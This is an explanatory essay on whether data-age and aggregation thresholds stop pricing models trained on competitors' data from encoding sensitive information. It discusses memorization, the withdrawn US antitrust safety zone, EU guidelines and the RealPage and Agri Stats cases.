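# Can data age and aggregation thresholds stop trained models from encoding sensitive information?

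## What a model can keep from its training data

Information exchange is the sharing of business data, such as prices, wages or output, among competitors, either directly or through a third party that collects the data and passes something back. Competition authorities watch it because a firm that can see its rivals' terms has less reason to undercut them. They have usually worried less when the data were old or when firms shared only an average over many contributors. In the 1990s the US agencies turned this view into a "safety zone" for surveys of data at least three months old from at least five firms. They withdrew the safety zone in 2023.

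Competitors' data can now go into software instead of a survey that people read. In the case considered here, a vendor sells rent-setting software to landlords who compete in the same city. The vendor collects their lease records, waits until every lease is more than a year old, trains a pricing model on them and then deletes the records. The landlords never see one another's figures, only the rents that the software recommends. Does the model still contain anything sensitive?

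Sensitive information here means competitively sensitive information, or nonpublic data that rivals could use to work out or influence each other's prices, wages or supply. Whether the vendor's model retains any of this data depends on what training does to the records.

### Training, parameters and runtime

Here is an invented set of eight leases from three landlords, all of them more than a year old.

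| Lease | Landlord | Apartment | Monthly rent | Increase offered at renewal | Tenant stayed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ash | standard | $1,400 | 3% | yes |
| 2 | Ash | standard | $1,450 | 3% | yes |
| 3 | Ash | standard | $1,500 | 3% | yes |
| 4 | Birch | standard | $1,500 | 8% | yes |
| 5 | Birch | standard | $1,550 | 8% | no |
| 6 | Birch | standard | $1,600 | 8% | yes |
| 7 | Cedar | standard | $1,500 | 3% | yes |
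| 8 | Cedar | top floor | $3,100 | 8% | yes |

A model is a formula with blanks in it, and its parameters are the numbers that fill the blanks. Suppose the vendor wants to predict whether a tenant will accept a rent increase and picks about the simplest formula there is:

chance of renewal = *a* − *b* × increase

Training searches for values of *a* and *b* that fit the table. The program might start at *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0, which means guessing 50 percent for everybody. It compares each guess with what happened (1 if the tenant stayed, 0 if not), squares the errors and adds them up, which gives 2.0. Then it changes the two numbers in whatever direction shrinks the total, and repeats. The lowest possible total for these eight leases is 0.75, at *a* = 1.15 and *b* = 0.05, with the increase measured in percentage points. The finished model predicts that every tenant stays with a 3 percent increase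 and that three in four stay with an 8 percent increase.

Commercial models have more parameters, sometimes billions, but are trained in broadly the same way. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024) describes a neural network as layers of nodes joined by connections, each with a weight that training adjusts until the inputs lead to the right outputs most of the time. A model doesn't have to be a neural network, though. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025), written for its settlement with RealPage, the largest American vendor of rent-setting software, defines model training broadly enough to include ordinary regression, such as the two-number formula above.

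Runtime is when the software uses the finished formula. When a manager at Ash opens the software, it applies *a* and *b* to the details of a lease about to expire and returns a recommended rent. This doesn't require any of Birch's records, which were used earlier, in training, and which the vendor may have erased since. But a vendor could also use Birch's data through a separate channel, by feeding its current rents into the software at runtime as an input to Ash's recommendation. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), which explains the RealPage settlement to the public, treats the two phases separately. The terms largely bar the use of rivals' nonpublic data at runtime but allow training on older data, within limits.

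### Records, group figures and relations

The vendor still has a handful of parameters after the table is deleted. Depending on the formula, these can encode a particular lease, a fact about a group of leases, or a general pattern in how tenants behave.

A model can memorize a particular training record, which means it retains that record as well as the patterns that the records share. Suppose the vendor also trains a model of rent levels, with one parameter for a base rent and one for a top-floor premium. Only lease 8 is on a top floor, so training has no other lease to set the premium from. The base settles at $1,500, the average of the other seven leases, and the premium at $1,600. Their sum is $3,100, exactly Cedar's rent. The model doesn't contain Cedar's name, but a rival who knows which building has the only penthouse in the area can still tell whose rent it is.

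But a model can get a record right without having memorized it. The same model also returns the exact rent for lease 7, $1,500. If it were retrained without lease 7, it would still answer $1,500, because the six remaining standard apartments average that amount. If it were retrained without lease 8, the penthouse, it would have no basis for a premium, so it would answer $1,500 and miss by more than half. Researchers call this comparison counterfactual memorization. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) contrasts it with a looser definition that counts anything a model can reproduce word for word, and so mistakes common sequences for memorized ones. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) similarly separates what a model retains about a specific datapoint from what it has learned about the process that generates such data. Differential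 privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one contributor's data can change what a computation releases, is also based on comparing results with and without one contributor.

Some models store training records directly instead of reducing them to parameters. Wired-Gov's *Privacy attacks on AI models*, a repost of a 2019 article by the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, gives two examples. A *k*-nearest-neighbours model prices an apartment by looking up the most similar ones in its stored records, so those records are included with the model. A support vector machine, which sorts cases into classes, keeps the training examples that fix the boundary between them. Anyone who buys either model gets the records it stores without any effort. The ICO's *Debunking data protection myths about AI* rejects some developers' argument that models do not "store" personal data and so fall outside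 the law.

A model can also keep figures about groups. If the vendor gives its rent model one parameter per landlord, training on the standard apartments will set them at $1,450 for Ash, $1,550 for Birch and $1,500 for Cedar. Birch's parameter describes Birch, but none of its tenants in particular. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses the term property inference for attempts to extract such global facts about the training data from a model. It distinguishes this from membership inference (finding out whether a given record was in the data) and reconstruction (recovering the record's contents).

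*How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) argues that property inference is hardly a privacy problem, because a general property of a data set reveals little about any one person in it. That is a fair point about people, but it applies less well to firms, whose secrets are often averages. In a commercial example from *Lessons Learned* (2022), a dating app probes a competitor's matching model for the age distribution of the competitor's customers and uses it to target advertising. This harms the competitor but does little harm to its customers. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks* makes an exception for federated learning, where several parties train a model jointly without pooling their raw data, if one party's data concern only one or a few people. Pooled business data have a similar weakness when what looks like a group figure rests on a single lease, as Cedar's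 $1,500 does.

That leaves the general relation, the 1.15 and the 0.05. Neither number is a tenant's rent or a group's average. They express how tenants in this market respond to an increase, and the model was built to apply them to tenants who never appeared in the table. EDPB notes that developers often design models trained on personal data to draw inferences about other people. RealPage has such a model, which predicts whether a tenant will renew at the rent the landlord has approved. NIST's list of attacks on training data has no entry for relations, which is reasonable because they are what the vendor sells. Suri and Evans (2021), in *Formalizing Distribution Inference Risks*, point out that even property inference is hard to distinguish from the ordinary purpose of statistical learning, which is to capture the statistical properties of a distribution.

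The three may also age differently. The rents in the table go out of date as the market moves, but the 0.05 may not. An age rule gives good protection only if the 0.05 goes out of date too.

### Disclosure and use

This model can cause two different harms. The first is disclosure, where someone learns a figure that belongs to a firm or a person, as a rival does when the software returns $3,100 for the penthouse. The second is use, where rivals set their prices with insight drawn from one another's data, even though nobody is shown a figure.

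Use is the less familiar of the two. Ash has only ever offered 3 percent, and all three of its tenants stayed. Ash cannot tell from its own records what would happen at 8 percent, because any line that predicts every tenant stays at 3 percent fits them equally well. Birch and Cedar have tried 8 percent, and the pooled model, which learned from their results, predicts that three in four tenants would stay. On an apartment that rents for $1,500 a month, a 3 percent increase brings Ash $540 over the year. An 8 percent increase brings $1,440 if the tenant stays. If the tenant leaves, and the apartment stands empty for a month and then lets at the old rent, Ash loses $1,500. The expected gain is $705, so the software recommends 8 percent. Ash's tenants then pay $75 a month more than they would have at 3 percent, though no one at Ash has seen Birch's records.

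With a steeper slope, the same arithmetic would have led Ash to hold its rents down, so pooled insight does not have to push prices up. Part of the worry is that the model replaces Ash's guesses about how far it can go and what Birch will do. When Ash, Birch and Cedar all use the same two numbers, they will tend to move together, which also leaves a tenant facing a higher rent with fewer cheaper places to go. Before algorithmic pricing, firms often needed an explicit agreement to keep their prices correlated over time. According to *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (2025), shared training data or a shared third-party algorithm can now produce the correlation without an agreement, and firms that adopt the same model simply because it is the best available are unlikely to be breaking competition law. The Justice Department started from a stricter principle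 in the RealPage case, that firms should not price on "insight drawn from their competitors' nonpublic, competitively sensitive data".

The two harms also fall on different people. Disclosure hurts people in the table, such as Cedar or the tenant in the penthouse. Use of the information hurts renters, most of whom are not in the table, and the landlords who supplied the records may well profit from it. So neither the landlords' consent nor a promise of confidentiality between them and the vendor does much to protect renters.

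A rule can stop one harm and leave the other. Even if the vendor stripped out the names, dropped the top-floor column and published nothing, Ash could still price on the 0.05. Or a law could forbid landlords to set rents with the pooled model while the vendor went on licensing it to mortgage lenders, any of whom could work out the penthouse's rent from it. *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (Dixon, 2026) reports that a federal judge approved the RealPage settlement in May 2026. The settlement treats the two harms separately. It forbids the company to show one landlord's nonpublic data to another, however old or aggregated, but allows sufficiently old data to be used in training.

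### Two kinds of threshold

Under the older rules, an age threshold lets firms share or use data once the data are older than a set age. An aggregation threshold lets someone release a statistic only if enough contributors supplied data for it and none of them accounts for too large a share of it.

Both rules made sense for a person reading a printed survey. Such a survey might summarize the eight leases as "three landlords, average rent $1,700." A manager at Ash cannot tell from this what Birch charges, and so cannot detect Birch secretly cutting its rents. Courts worried largely about this kind of monitoring. In *Todd v. Exxon*, a case about oil companies that exchanged pay data, a federal appeals court observed that prices tied to particular parties and transactions can help to police a secret agreement, and that courts therefore prefer industry averages. The dominance condition is also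 useful, because the penthouse alone raises the average from $1,500 to $1,700. The rents were out of date by the time the survey had circulated by post, and a manager who set prices by hand had no easy way to update them.

When Doha Mekki, then a senior official in the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, announced the withdrawal of the safety zones, she recalled that the agencies wrote them when firms shared information in manila envelopes and by fax (Mekki, 2023, *Principal Deputy Assistant Attorney General Doha Mekki of the Antitrust Division Delivers Remarks*). She said some of the old rules of thumb "may well have been defensible" given slow communications, manual pricing and imprecise reporting. A survey from that period gave its readers averages, and a landlord would have needed the leases themselves to work out the 0.05.

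## The antitrust safety zone: three months, five firms, 25 percent

The safety zone began as part of the Clinton administration's health care reform. In September 1993 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce US antitrust law, issued six policy statements for hospitals and doctors. Officials believed that uncertainty about the law was holding up mergers and joint projects that could lower costs, according to *Antitrust Enforcement Policy Statements Issued for Health Care Industry* (1993). One of the statements covered hospitals that took part in surveys of prices and wages. By 1996 there were nine statements, and the one on surveys, now Statement 6, applied to health care providers in general.

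The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission promised in their *Statements of Antitrust Enforcement Policy in Health Care* (1996) not to challenge conduct inside a safety zone "absent extraordinary circumstances", which they expected to be rare. They wanted tests that had only a few factors and were easy for a hospital to apply.

### The conditions

Statement 6, the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission's *Provider Participation in Exchanges of Price and Cost Information*, covers only written surveys, and only if they meet all of these conditions:

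- A third party manages the survey. This could be a purchaser, a government agency, a consultant, a university or a trade association.
- The participants supply information based on data more than three months old.
- At least five providers report data for each statistic that the survey releases.
- No provider's data make up more than 25 percent of any statistic, on a weighted basis.
- Nobody who receives the results can identify what a particular provider charges or pays.

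The agencies thought such surveys were useful. A hospital might learn from one that its pay is too low to attract good nurses, and an insurer might learn what a procedure usually costs. But competitors could also use a survey to tell each other what price level they would all accept. The agencies called the conditions "a careful balancing" of these benefits and that risk.

The agencies did not explain each condition separately, but the purpose of each is fairly clear. Having a third party run the survey keeps hospitals from seeing each other's raw figures and having an occasion to discuss them. The three-month wait keeps current prices out. The five-provider minimum means every average combines several firms' prices, and the 25 percent cap on each provider's weight keeps any one of them from dominating the average. In an invented example, one hospital performs 80 percent of a town's hip replacements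 at $1,000 each, and four others charge $800. The average is $960, close to the big hospital's own price. If that hospital's weight were 25 percent, the average would be $850.

The 25 percent cap alone requires at least four contributors. The fifth can be much smaller than the rest, so a survey of four large hospitals and one small clinic could qualify. The ban on identification covers surveys that meet the numerical thresholds but still reveal a contributor's data, such as one that prints the highest price among ten hospitals in a town where everyone knows which hospital is the most expensive.

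A survey of Ash, Birch and Cedar would fall outside the safety zone. It has three landlords, fewer than the required five, and Ash and Birch each supply three of the eight leases, or 37.5 percent, which is over the 25 percent limit.

Statement 5, the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission's *Providers' Collective Provision of Fee-Related Information to Purchasers of Health Care Services*, covers competing providers who jointly give fee information to a purchaser such as an insurer. The purchaser could receive current data, because the three-month, five-provider and 25 percent limits applied only to information that the competing providers could see. A consultant could therefore collect every hospital's present fees and pass them to an insurer, as long as the hospitals saw only averages that met those limits. Predictions or views about future fees fell outside the zone, as did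 joint negotiations and boycotts.

Neither statement limits how long the third party may keep the figures or what else it may do with them. This omission mattered little when the third party was a consultant who sent back a table of averages, but it matters more when a software vendor uses the figures to train a pricing model, because a recommended rent isn't obviously a "disseminated statistic."

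The age and aggregation conditions guard against disclosure, but the agencies mainly feared coordination, a harm that comes from how information is used. Preventing disclosure prevents coordination only if competitors need to see one another's figures to coordinate.

### Why a price agreement needs fresh, detailed data

Economists had good reason to think that sharing data helps firms collude. Firms that agree to keep prices high each have an incentive to cheat, so the agreement lasts only if the others can detect cheating. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018), in *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels*, trace the idea to a 1964 paper by the economist George Stigler and find it repeated in textbooks and in the US agencies' merger guidelines.

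Suppose five landlords secretly agree to charge $1,500 for a standard apartment. Any one of them could earn more by quietly offering $1,400 and filling its empty units. Suppose a landlord earns $100,000 a month while the agreement holds, $150,000 while it cheats unnoticed and $60,000 during a price war. If the others would respond to cheating with a six-month price war, the cheater would lose $240,000 compared with keeping to the agreement. Cheating is therefore unprofitable if the landlord is caught after one month, when it has gained only $50,000, but profitable if nobody notices for five months, when it has gained $250,000.

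With older data, landlords take longer to notice a rival's rent cut. Averaging makes the cut harder to detect, because one landlord's $100 cut lowers a five-firm average by only $20. A drop that small could just as well come from a slow season, and the other landlords can't tell from the average whom to punish.

The delay needed depends on the market. In this example a three-month wait would leave the cheat with $150,000, which is too little to break up the agreement. The agencies did not say how they chose three months.

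### Cartels that chose to know less

Some cartels have deliberately kept members from seeing each other's figures. Sugaya and Wolitzky describe a cartel in isostatic graphite, a material for electrodes and semiconductors, whose members passed around a calculator at meetings in Italy and each entered their own sales. Each member could see the total and work out its own market share, but not anyone else's. A European cartel in copper plumbing tubes started with a spreadsheet of each producer's deliveries, then switched in 1998 to aggregate figures from a statistical bureau. Both cartels were plainly illegal, so a wish to stay within the law does not easily explain why they hid individual figures.

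Sugaya and Wolitzky argue that information helps a cartel member decide when and where to cheat, an effect the traditional view leaves out. Information also makes cheating easier to detect and helps the cartel match its prices to market conditions.

Their main theorem concerns cartels that divide up the market, so that each firm sells only in a home territory where its costs are lowest. A firm can tell when a rival enters its territory, and it can set its home prices without knowing demand elsewhere. Detailed figures on the other firms therefore only help it see when another territory is worth invading. Under these assumptions, an agreement becomes harder to sustain as firms observe each other's prices and sales more precisely.

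The evidence that real cartels worked this way is thin. Three of four cartels that relied heavily on coarse data had divided the market, compared with ten of twenty others, but Sugaya and Wolitzky say the correlation is not statistically significant. Cartels may also have used coarse data because firms report more willingly when rivals won't see their numbers. In other work, the same economists found that full transparency is best for a cartel in some standard models of competition, so the result depends on the kind of market.

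Landlords in one city usually haven't divided it into territories, so the theorem does not directly apply to them. A newer model, in Sugaya and Wolitzky's *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure* (2026), comes closer. In it, competing firms all take price recommendations from one algorithm. The algorithm has access to the state of demand, which the firms cannot see, and it discloses only what will maximize their joint profit. In the basic model, the best policy is to report demand truthfully when it is below some cutoff, and to reveal only that it is high when it is above the cutoff.

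Suppose that customers buy *s* − *p* units at price *p*, production costs nothing, and *s* is equally likely to be anywhere from 10 to 20. A monopolist would charge *s*/2. Let the cutoff be 16. If *s* is 12, the algorithm reports 12 and recommends a price of 6. If *s* is 17, it reports only that *s* is above 16. The firms then expect *s* to average 18, so they follow a recommendation to charge 9, more than the 8.50 a fully informed monopolist would charge. Undercutting is most tempting when demand is strongest, and the firms don't know how strong it is. Prices are higher and consumers are worse off than under a cartel that can observe demand directly.

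Sugaya and Wolitzky offer this as a benchmark and acknowledge that a company like RealPage may not aim to maximize its clients' joint profit. They also cite work by Harrington and Ortner, in which full disclosure is best for the cartel because the uncertainty concerns each firm's own demand, not the whole market's.

Still, these results weaken the case for treating coarse data as harmless. The calculator in the graphite cartel would have failed the three-month test, because its sales figures were fresh. But the members chose to aggregate their data, which is supposed to make collusion harder. Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner (2026), in *The Value of Privacy in Cartels*, studied a ring of bidders that kept the winning bid secret from its designated losers when it feared that one of them would defect. This matters in court because, as Wolitzky told MIT News, firms accused of price-fixing defend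 themselves by saying that they weren't sharing much information.

### What US courts look at

The safety zone described the two agencies' enforcement policy. It did not bind courts, and private plaintiffs could still sue over a survey that met every condition. In 1996 the agencies complained that some readers took the zones to be the limits of what the law allowed, although conduct outside them was not presumed illegal. Companies outside health care copied the numbers anyway, and the Justice Department did not withdraw the statements until February 2023 (Lomax and Dunlop 2023, *Health Care Antitrust Without the Health Care Guidelines*).

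Antitrust law itself sets no numerical thresholds. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat an agreement to fix prices as illegal whatever its effects. They judge an exchange of information without such an agreement under the "rule of reason", weighing its harm to competition against its benefits.

In *United States v. Container Corp.* (1969), eighteen makers of cardboard boxes had given each other price information without agreeing to stick to any price. Together they held 90 percent of the market in the Southeast. The Supreme Court found that the exchange stabilized prices and broke the law, but left it unclear whether every such exchange was illegal. In *United States v. Gypsum* (1978), it explained that exchanging price data can sometimes make a market more competitive, and told judges to decide whether an exchange is legal by looking mainly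 at the structure of the industry and the nature of the information.

The most detailed account of the second factor is Sonia Sotomayor's appeals court opinion in *Todd v. Exxon Corp* (Sotomayor, 2001). She explains why courts prefer averages, and also considers how old the data are and whether the public can see them. Sharing past prices raises less concern than sharing current ones, and sharing future prices raises the most. Publication helps because buyers, or in this case employees, can use the information too.

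The suit alleged that fourteen oil and petrochemical companies, which employed 80 to 90 percent of the industry's workforce, shared pay data to hold down salaries. An outside consultant, Towers Perrin, compiled the surveys, as the safety zone would require. But the companies allegedly exchanged current salaries and future budgets, and could order breakdowns covering as few as three competitors. The court held that the allegations were strong enough for the case to go ahead, without deciding whether they were true.

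The safety zone omits two of the factors in these cases, publication and market structure. Statement 6 did not require anyone to show the survey to patients or nurses. A survey by the only five hospitals in a city could qualify as easily as one by five hospitals out of fifty, although collusion is usually easier among a few firms.

*Todd* also shows how competitors can make unlike things comparable. Coordination is harder when products differ, and no two companies have exactly the same jobs. The oil companies allegedly matched their positions to a set of benchmark jobs at Chevron and applied percentage adjustments for differences in responsibility. Exxon could match 70 to 80 percent of its jobs to the benchmarks. Sotomayor concluded that the companies had in effect created the comparability that the market lacked. A pricing model similarly lets a landlord compare a penthouse with a standard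 apartment by putting a value on the top floor.

### Europe's one-year yardstick

European law has no safety zone for information exchange, according to a law-firm summary on JD Supra. For a long time, though, lawyers had a rough threshold of one year, from a case about tractors.

The European Commission's *UK Agricultural Tractor Registration Exchange* (1992) concerned eight suppliers that sold almost nine in ten new tractors in Britain. Through their trade association, they could look up each other's sales by model, dealer territory and postcode sector, and see daily national figures. The Commission found that the exchange broke the law insofar as it identified the sales of individual competitors. It had no objection in principle to industry totals, unless a breakdown covered fewer than ten tractors, because rivals might then work out who had sold them.

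This threshold is based on sales, not the number of firms, so it fails when a market has only two suppliers. Each can subtract its own sales from the total to get the other's. For this reason, Japan's competition authority refused to let the two firms in the titanium sponge industry exchange even totals, according to *Information exchange in cartels* (Awaya and Krishna, 2020).

The one-year figure appears in a footnote to the 2023 Horizontal Guidelines, in which the European Commission explains how it applies competition law to cooperation between rivals. The footnote cites the tractor case and a later steel case, in which the Commission treated company-specific data more than a year old as historical and therefore not restrictive of competition. Under the European yardstick, data had to be older than under the American one, but could then include figures for individual firms.

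The guidelines do not make one year a rule. Data may count as historical if they are several times older than the industry's average pricing cycle, or than its average contract length if that shows how often prices change. The age of the information that firms in the sector usually rely on also matters. The guidelines cite a case involving Sony in which the EU's General Court found past auction results highly relevant to competitors, both for monitoring one another and for bidding on future contracts.

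These tests give conflicting answers for the vendor that waits until every lease is more than a year old. If leases run for a year, the data would need to be several years old. If the pricing cycle is one day because the software changes asking rents daily, last month's data are historical. If landlords rely on models that learn from five years of leases, data from a four-year-old lease are still in use.

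The Commission considers an exchange of aggregated information unlikely to restrict competition unless it is among a few firms with a large share of the market. In a very tight and stable oligopoly, even an average price may be enough to support collusion. If the average falls below a certain level, the firms know that someone has cheated, and they can all cut prices in response without knowing who. The European Union's *Information Sharing in Competition Policy* (2026), a note to the OECD, goes further and rejects any general threshold, arguing that it is impossible to define in the abstract a level of detail below which information about competitors' future conduct cannot reduce uncertainty.

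The guidelines also suggest that raw data may be less sensitive than data already processed into meaningful information, particularly if each firm processes the raw data in its own way. The vendor's landlords, by contrast, never see the leases and all rely on the same model.

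## Why US regulators withdrew the safety zone

On February 2, 2023, Doha Mekki told a conference in Miami that the Justice Department would revisit or withdraw the safety zones. The department withdrew them the next day, and the FTC followed on July 14. Between those dates, the American Action Forum complained in *Justice Department Withdraws Health Care Antitrust Enforcement Policy Statements* that withdrawal by only one of the two agencies was "sowing further confusion".

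Along with the rule on surveys, the agencies withdrew the rest of the 1996 document, which covered subjects such as hospital mergers. They also withdrew a 2011 statement on accountable care organizations, which are groups of doctors and hospitals that jointly look after Medicare patients. But information sharing was the only subject on which either agency said the old text was too lenient.

### The reasons the agencies gave

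The reason that concerns trained models comes from Mekki's speech. The three-month rule assumes that data become less valuable to a competitor as they age, but Mekki argued that machine learning and pricing algorithms can make historical data more valuable for some products. An algorithm might also infer a competitor's strategy from large amounts of old, averaged data, which would make the distinctions between old and current data, and between averages and individual figures, matter less.

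Mekki made two claims that need different evidence. The first is that people can learn lasting lessons from old data, as Ash learned from the eight leases how many tenants would accept an 8 percent increase. The second, which is harder to show, is that old data reveal what a particular rival is doing now. Mekki offered both as general observations about the technology, not as findings from a case.

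When the agencies formally withdrew the statements, neither the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Withdraws Outdated Enforcement Policy Statements* nor the FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Withdraws Healthcare Enforcement Policy Statements* mentioned algorithms. The FTC cited Mekki's speech only for her complaint that companies had stretched the rule.

One FTC complaint, unrelated to models, was that companies had sometimes relied on the safety zone in industries the agencies "never contemplated", including to share wage and benefit data with other employers. The agencies gave little detail, but the law firm Foley & Lardner confirmed the practice. Its *DOJ Withdraws Policy Statements That Defined Limited Safe Harbor for Information Sharing* described wide use of the health care statements to assess price and wage surveys in a range of industries. This shows that the rule was used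 beyond its original purpose, but not that its numerical thresholds were wrong. A survey of five chemical companies is no more dangerous than a survey of five hospitals unless the chemical market is more concentrated.

Mekki also argued that competitors who share data through an intermediary can do as much harm as those who share it directly, and sometimes more. The safety zone had treated the third party as a safeguard, but Mekki argued that a third party can also make the exchange work well. This reason is only partly about models, because the intermediary can be a software vendor or a consultant, as in *Todd*.

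Finally, both agencies said that health care had changed since the 1990s. The Justice Department said the market had changed and "as a result" the statements were too permissive about information sharing, but it did not say which changes it meant. If mergers have left fewer hospitals in a city, five contributors now make up more of the market than they did in 1993. That would be a good argument against the five-firm minimum, but the agencies did not make it.

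### More guidance goes

The two agencies still had general guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors in any industry. These contained no three-month rule, but they treated sharing current or future plans as generally more worrying than sharing historical data, and sharing individual firms' data as more worrying than sharing averages that hid each firm's figures. In December 2024 the agencies withdrew these guidelines as well. This time they put the technological argument in writing, naming artificial intelligence and algorithmic pricing among the developments the guidelines failed to address. They also objected to safe harbors that had no basis in the antitrust statutes.

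The FTC approved the decision three to two. Andrew Ferguson, who became the commission's chair the following month, dissented, partly because the agencies had no replacement for the guidelines.

In January 2025 the agencies issued new guidelines on business activities that affect workers, replacing guidance from 2016. Under the 2016 guidance, exchanging wage data might be lawful if a neutral third party ran the exchange, the data were relatively old, and each figure combined enough sources to conceal them. Under the new guidelines, employers can break the law by exchanging pay information through a third party or an algorithm, even if they are free to ignore the resulting pay recommendations.

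### What companies lost

Companies had found the safety zone useful because it was simple. Davis Polk, in *DOJ withdraws three outdated healthcare antitrust policies*, wrote that many industries had relied on it for roughly three decades and that conduct they had thought safe now carried unforeseen risks. Keller and Heckman, in *Justice Department Changes Antitrust Policies Evaluating Statistical and Other Information*, advised that a statistical program would now need separate, coordinated reviews by its sponsor, the participating companies and their lawyers.

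A large trade association can pay for that, but a small one may drop the survey instead. Some surveys are worth keeping, because nurses lose out if their hospital no longer learns that it pays them too little. The critics wrote within weeks of the withdrawal, so they were predicting that surveys might close and did not count actual closures.

The agencies replied that they would judge each case on its facts. The Justice Department said this would let it evaluate conduct better, and both agencies referred companies to their recent enforcement actions for guidance. They added that the statements had never created legal rights. According to the National Law Review's *Out with the Old* (2023), the department also said it would not replace the withdrawn statements. But learning the rules from enforcement takes years. The department sued Agri Stats, which became its main example, in September 2023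 and settled in May 2026. For more than three years after the withdrawal, companies looking to that case for guidance would have found only accusations.

### Agri Stats and the price of being below average

Agri Stats, an Indiana company founded in 1985, compiles reports for meat processors. It takes data directly from their accounting systems, audits and converts the data to common measures, and sends the results back. Its subscribers sold at least 90 percent of the country's broilers, or chickens raised for meat. The government's complaint, in the Federal Register's *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (2026), accuses the company of running an illegal information exchange among producers of chicken, pork and turkey.

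Agri Stats would not have qualified for the safety zone because its weekly reports used data from the previous week, its monthly reports used data 30 to 60 days old, and some product categories had only two sellers. The case therefore shows what competitors can do with averages and data without names, but not that a survey meeting every condition could do harm.

The sales reports mostly gave averages. In one example from the complaint, a report on marinated chicken drumsticks in jumbo trays showed a processor its share of national sales that week (about 19 percent), the average price, the price that the top quarter of sales had fetched, and the rank of its own price, seventh out of eight. It also showed how much revenue the processor had lost by charging less than the average. The report did not show what each rival charged, but the processor could tell that six of its seven rivals charged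 more, so a customer who objected to an increase would have few cheaper places to go.

The government alleged that processors used these comparisons to raise prices. In 2010 Tyson set out to close a gap of 3.8 cents a pound between its prices and the national average for packaged fresh chicken, and by May 2012 it had raised its own average by more than 20 percent. Its rivals were raising prices too, so the national average kept rising as Tyson tried to catch up. Sanderson Farms listed its customers by how far below the Agri Stats price they paid, and asked them to pay more. Executives at Smithfield and Tyson testified that they knew of no case where their companies had used the sales reports to cut a price.

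Because the adjustments went only one way, they could push prices up even if no processor learned a rival's price. Suppose three processors sell equal amounts of the same cut at 90, 100 and 110 cents, and each sees only its own price and the average, which is 100. The lowest-priced processor raises its price to 100, which raises the average to 103.3. The two processors now below the average move up to it, which raises the average to 105.6, and so on until all three charge 110. An age threshold would slow this process, because each round would have to wait for the next average, but it would not reverse it.

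The Justice Department's economic expert, Marc Rysman, looked for this pattern in the chicken data. In a competitive market, unusually high prices should fall about as often as unusually low ones rise. Rysman found that processors were nearly twice as likely to raise a price Agri Stats marked as low as to cut one it marked as high. Agri Stats also suspended its pork and turkey reports in late 2019, so Rysman could compare prices with and without them. After adjusting for other influences, he estimated that pork prices fell by up to 14.7 percent and turkey prices by up to 13.6 percent.

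These are large effects, but they come from the plaintiffs' expert, and no trial tested them. The suspension also came just before the pandemic disrupted meat production and restaurant demand, so the estimates depend heavily on how well the adjustments for those disruptions worked. The bacon results are helpful here because Rysman estimated both that prices rose by more than 20 percent after Agri Stats began reporting on bacon and that they fell by about 8.6 percent after it stopped.

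Agri Stats denied the allegations. Its lawyer told Pork Business, in *US DOJ Files Meat Industry Antitrust Case Against Agri Stats*, that its benchmarking helps keep production costs and prices low. A processor that learns its plant uses more labor than others can fix the problem. In its explanation of the settlement, the U.S. Department of Justice accepted that sharing information can make inefficient firms more efficient, but added that firms have less reason to innovate if rivals can quickly copy them.

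### Decoding the reports

Other Agri Stats reports listed costs and output plant by plant, with a line number in place of each plant's name. Each report came with a list of the contributing companies and plants. The government alleged that processors routinely matched the line numbers to the plants. A Butterball employee boasted that they could identify the companies in one turkey report "with 100% certainty". An employee at Mountaire, a chicken producer, considered decoding the reports part of her official duties. Tyson staff from several departments met for what they called the "naming process".

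Processors often identified a plant by a peculiarity that people in the industry would recognize, such as an unusual product. They could then find the same plant in other reports because Agri Stats often gave figures to four decimal places. If a plant had a yield of 71.3862 percent, for example, no other plant would have that number. Tyson's director of competitive intelligence described this method in his testimony. The government also alleged that subscribers had told Agri Stats about the decoding and that the company did nothing to stop it.

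Some of the figures also indicated future production, even though they recorded past events. Agri Stats reported how many breeder chicks each plant's suppliers had placed on farms. These birds, the parents of the chickens that people eat, begin to lay about six months later, so a processor that plans to expand has to place more of them well in advance. Agri Stats' manual explained that the figures help to forecast future production. In a 2009 call, the head of Sanderson Farms told investors that Agri Stats data showed nobody was going to "ramp up", so there was no sense in Sanderson doing so. A placement figure that was three months and a day old would have met the safety zone's age condition but still given about three months' notice of a rival's plans.

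### New thresholds in the settlement

The parties settled on May 7, 2026, eleven days before the scheduled trial date, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures End of Unlawful Meat Price Coordination* (2026). Agri Stats must end its sales reports and stop giving processors most data on individual plants and companies. The data it can still share must meet new age and aggregation thresholds, most of which are looser than those the department had called too permissive.

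| | Safety zone, 1996 | Agri Stats reports under the settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum age | more than three months | 45 days on average; 90 days for data that reflect production decisions |
| Fewest contributors to a statistic | five | three |
| Largest share for one contributor | 25 percent | 70 percent |
| May the reports cover rivals' prices? | yes | no |
| Must buyers have access? | no | yes, to most reports |

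The limits on contributors apply to statistics that reflect at least half of the sales in a segment of the meat market. A processor that supplies 70 percent of the data practically determines the average, but readers will no longer learn how many processors contributed or who they were. The table also shows that the department now relies less on the age of the data and the number of contributors than on what the reports cover and who can buy them.

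Access matters because the adjustments go one way. A supermarket paying 110 cents can't know that the average is 100 if only processors can see the report. With access, it can ask for a lower price, which puts some downward pressure on prices. For this reason the department let Express Markets, an Agri Stats subsidiary, continue to sell its price averages, which are less detailed and open to any buyer. Those reports can add a product category only if it includes at least five processors, none with more than 50 percent of sales, and a customer that isn't a meat processor requests it.

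The American Economic Liberties Project, in *Economic Liberties Condemns DOJ for Dropping Agri Stats Meatpacking Cartel Case* (2026), called the settlement "a slap on the wrist" and complained that the company had avoided a public trial. Without a trial, no judge or jury decided whether the reports broke the law, so the settlement binds Agri Stats but resolves little for anyone else.

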